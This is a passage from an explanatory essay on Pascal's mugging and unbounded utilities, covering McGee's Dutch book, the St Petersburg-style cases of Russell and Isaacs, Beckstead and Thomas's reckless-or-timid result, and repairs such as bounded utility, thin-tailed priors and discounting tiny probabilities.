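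Another idea is to sum only the differences between paying and refusing, in the hope that most of the enormous terms cancel. *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations* develops a theory of this type, building on the philosopher Mark Colyvan's work on relative expectations. But a small change to de Blanc's construction, one that isn't in either proof, defeats this approach too. Suppose each hypothesis gives its enormous result if the victim refuses and some fixed, ordinary result if he pays. The differences are then as large as the original terms, and their sum doesn't converge either.

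In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell (2025) looks for rules that could rank options even when they have no expected utility. Under these rules, the ranking should stay the same if the value of every outcome is increased by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number, and it should reverse if good and bad are swapped. These constraints are reasonable, but they don't determine how probable the mugger's threat is or which of two dangers is greater.

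De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The utility function could depend on something other than perceptions, or it could be uncomputable. The agent could also rule out some computable environments. He suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest answer, since it guarantees that the sum converges.

### McGee's bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who remarked that anybody whose degrees of belief break the axioms of probability is open to one. The mugger's victim can avoid Ramsey's Dutch book by obeying the axioms. But the philosopher Vann McGee, in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999), constructed one for people whose beliefs obey the axioms but whose utilities are unbounded.

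Arntzenius and colleagues give a version in which a bookmaker tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The table shows the first five of infinitely many bets, in utils.

| | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 | On toss 5 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | | | | | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | | | | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | | −10 | +21 | | | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | | | −22 | +45 | | 0.0625 |
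| Bet 5 | | | | −46 | +93 | 0.03125 |

Every bet has a positive expected value, so an expected-utility maximiser who considers them one at a time will accept them all. But whenever he wins one bet, he loses 1 util more on the next. If the first tails comes on toss 3, for example, he wins 21 on the third bet and loses 22 on the fourth. He also loses 1 util on the first bet if the coin never lands tails, so his net loss is exactly 1 util whatever happens.

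The expected values in the last column add up to 2, yet the whole set is worth −1. After any finite number of bets, there is still one large win that no later bet has cancelled, but after all of them every such win has been cancelled. The scheme needs stakes that roughly double each time, which a limit on utility would prevent, so McGee concluded that a rational agent's utilities must be bounded. Being suspicious of muggers doesn't protect the victim here, since the coin is fair and the bookmaker always pays.

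Arntzenius and colleagues reject McGee's conclusion. They imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and invites Eve to take as many as she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden, and staying there matters more to her than any amount of apple. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, because a single piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, but if she takes them all, she has to leave. In their view, infinitely many bets can likewise each be good but be bad when taken together.

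On this account, someone who faces all of McGee's bets at once should choose among whole sets of bets. Accepting a finite number is better than accepting none, which is better than accepting all. There is no best set, just as there is no best number of pieces for Eve to take. Someone who must decide on one bet at a time, and can't commit himself in advance, may reason perfectly at every step and still lose. Arntzenius and colleagues attribute the loss to his inability to bind himself to a plan, not to irrationality.

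Yudkowsky gives a similar answer in *Trust in Bayes*. He compares the bets to an offer of as many dollars as you name. A larger number would always be better, but this doesn't mean you should leave with nothing. He adds that limiting utility would not remove such puzzles. A person whose utility can never reach 1 could still swap 0.5 utils today for 0.75 tomorrow, then 0.75 for 0.875 the day after, and keep swapping forever without receiving anything.

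One reader, Neel Krishnaswami, objected that the value of a whole set of bets must equal the sum of their separate values, because otherwise choosing by expected value doesn't lead to the best outcome. A limit on total utility guarantees this equality for McGee's bets. Krishnaswami thought that Yudkowsky was now defending Dutch books as rational. Being open to a Dutch book is a real drawback, but McGee's bets guarantee a loss only to someone who accepts infinitely many of them, which nobody could finish doing in an ordinary lifetime.

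### A loss that takes only two decisions

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, found a loss that requires only finitely many decisions. In their example, Lin values money in proportion to its amount, without limit, and owns a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble that pays in dollars. Somebody in Long Beach offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket to a separate but identical gamble. The return trip costs $50, so Lin expects to come out ahead and sets off.

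On the doorstep, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own ticket, which she hasn't yet played, is worth more to her than any finite sum, and so more than $116. She goes home with the ticket she started with, $50 poorer than if she had never left. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won, since its prize was certain to be finite.

Lin's case is more ordinary than Eve's, in which no option was best. Lin made two choices that together left her certain to be worse off than if she had stayed at home. Arntzenius and colleagues could say that each choice was reasonable at the time. Russell and Isaacs reply that this defence would also excuse people who break the standard theory in everyday cases with only a few possible outcomes.

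They trace the trouble to a principle that Lin breaks. If one option is at least as good as another given each possible answer to some question, and better given at least one, it should be better overall, even if the question has infinitely many possible answers. Preferences that obey this principle can't include an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before. The principle still allows some infinite values, so it doesn't require a strict numerical limit on utility. But it rules out the mugger's endless supply of bigger offers, and a matching condition rules out ever-growing threats.

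Mathematicians can make room for unbounded utilities by weakening other parts of the theory, but this has drawbacks. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, show that an agent who gives the St Petersburg gamble an infinite value can't be indifferent between all pairs of gambles that offer the same prizes with the same probabilities. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* goes further and suggests that people with such utilities may have to stop representing uncertainty with probabilities.

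### The devil's trades

The victim could try to repair his theory by limiting his utilities, by assigning vast harms a low probability from the start, or by ignoring tiny probabilities. All three have drawbacks, some of which follow from a general result in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023).

In their story, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you 10 years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the reward by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely, so each seems well worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

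If each ticket is better than the last, and "better than" carries over from one step to the next, the final ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it will give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one, and timid if it sometimes refuses a slightly lower probability of a reward, however much larger the reward is. Every theory must be reckless or timid, or deny that "better than" carries over. An expected-utility maximiser with unbounded utilities is reckless, and the mugger relies on the same attitude to harms.

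### Limiting utility

Suppose no harm can be worse than L utils. The expected loss from refusing a threat is then at most L multiplied by the probability that the threat is true. Bostrom's Pascal believes the mugger with a probability of 10^−16 and values his wallet at 1 util. If L is below 10^16 utils, he can refuse every offer without considering why the mugger chose his number. Since 10^16 utils is about 27 trillion years of happiness, the limit needn't be especially strict. But if the limit is 10^20, a large enough offer still has an expected value of 10,000 utils, so Pascal needs another reason to refuse, which the mugger's motives might provide.

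A limit on utility makes expected utilities converge and stops McGee's stakes from growing, but it leads to some very cautious choices. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a person for whom 10^10 years of happiness is already close to the limit. He can choose between two coin tosses. The first gives him 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives him 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. He chooses the first because the extra second of misery matters more to him than the extra happy years. Yudkowsky complained that an agent with a bounded utility function would eventually prefer a 50% chance of a decillion units of fun to a 49.99% chance of 3^^^3 units, which he called "simply stupid".

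A limit on harm is even harder to accept. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of bad life become less bad as they accumulate. With a limit, how bad it is to torture people here would also depend on how much suffering already existed in distant galaxies. If enough did, the mugger could carry out his threat and make the world hardly any worse.

The victim may also be unsure whether utility has a limit. Beckstead and Thomas show that if he applies expected utility theory to moral uncertainty, and respects whatever all the moral theories he takes seriously agree on, his utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. If any of those functions is unlimited, so is the sum. He can avoid this by following only the theory he finds most plausible, but then he ignores all the others, including any he finds almost as plausible.

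*The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) considers a related repair, which uses an agent's attitude to risk to evaluate options that would otherwise have no expected value, but does not ultimately endorse it. Beckstead and Thomas show that one well-known method of accounting for risk, which gives extra weight to the probabilities of bad outcomes, is still reckless if utilities are unbounded.

### Making vast harms improbable from the start

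The victim can keep unbounded utilities if his prior has thin tails, meaning that the probability it assigns to a harm falls quickly enough as the harm grows. The leverage penalty combined with a simplicity prior is an example. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to it because the probability of a hypothesis depends on the harm it predicts, and no computer can calculate a positive lower limit on that probability for every hypothesis.

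Beliefs like this can fit the standard theory. Wakker's (1993) *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* extends the classical foundations of expected utility to unbounded utilities, including any distribution with a finite average. The victim can therefore meet the second demand as long as he never believes that he faces something like a St Petersburg gamble. The larger a prize on Lin's ticket or a win in McGee's bets, the more he would have to doubt that anybody would pay it. If he thinks a prize twice as large is half as likely to arrive, but expects to pay his own losses in full, he will refuse McGee's later bets.

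Critics call this response dogmatic, since the victim seems to pick his beliefs because he dislikes what follows from the alternatives. If he gives infinite rewards a probability of zero, a million years in heaven could not persuade him that it will last forever. Defenders answer that a preference for simple hypotheses is also an assumption we need before we can learn anything from experience. The comparison helps their case a little, but a preference for simplicity doesn't depend on how good or bad a hypothesis would be if true.

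Even with thin tails, the victim still needs the argument from the maximising mugger. Thin tails keep his expected loss finite before the mugger speaks, but once the victim hears a number, he can refuse only if enough liars make threats of that size, as they will if the argument is right. Of the three repairs, only this one still depends on the muggers' motives.

### Ignoring small probabilities

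The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that we should treat very small probabilities as zero. A victim who ignores any probability below one in 100,000 can refuse Bostrom's mugger at once, however large the offer and whatever the mugger wants. He can also stop worrying about the two shops and about threats he has made up himself. He doesn't need the argument from the maximising mugger for any threat he finds that improbable.

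Whether a probability counts as small depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If the devil offers you an even chance of ten happy years, that chance seems far too large to ignore. But those years could unfold in countless different ways, each with a tiny probability. If you ignored every one of them, you would think the offer worthless.

Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a more careful rule, which sets aside the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a small total probability at each end, and uses them only to break ties. This rule also prevents McGee's sure loss. With a threshold of one in 100,000, a bettor would refuse the seventeenth bet, because its loss, at one in 65,536, is probable enough to count, while its gain, at one in 131,072, is not. If the first tails came on toss 16, he would keep his winnings from the sixteenth bet.

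The difficulty is that a chance of creating 10^80 good lives that falls just below the threshold would be no better than a chance of creating a single life that falls just above it. The mugger can exploit this by offering enough evidence to raise the probability of his threat above the threshold. If utility has no limit, he can then demand everything the victim owns.

Small risks also add up. Suppose somebody offers the victim a penny to take a one in 200,000 chance of death, and he ignores the danger and accepts. If he treats each such offer separately and keeps accepting, he has a 99% chance of dying before he earns $10,000.
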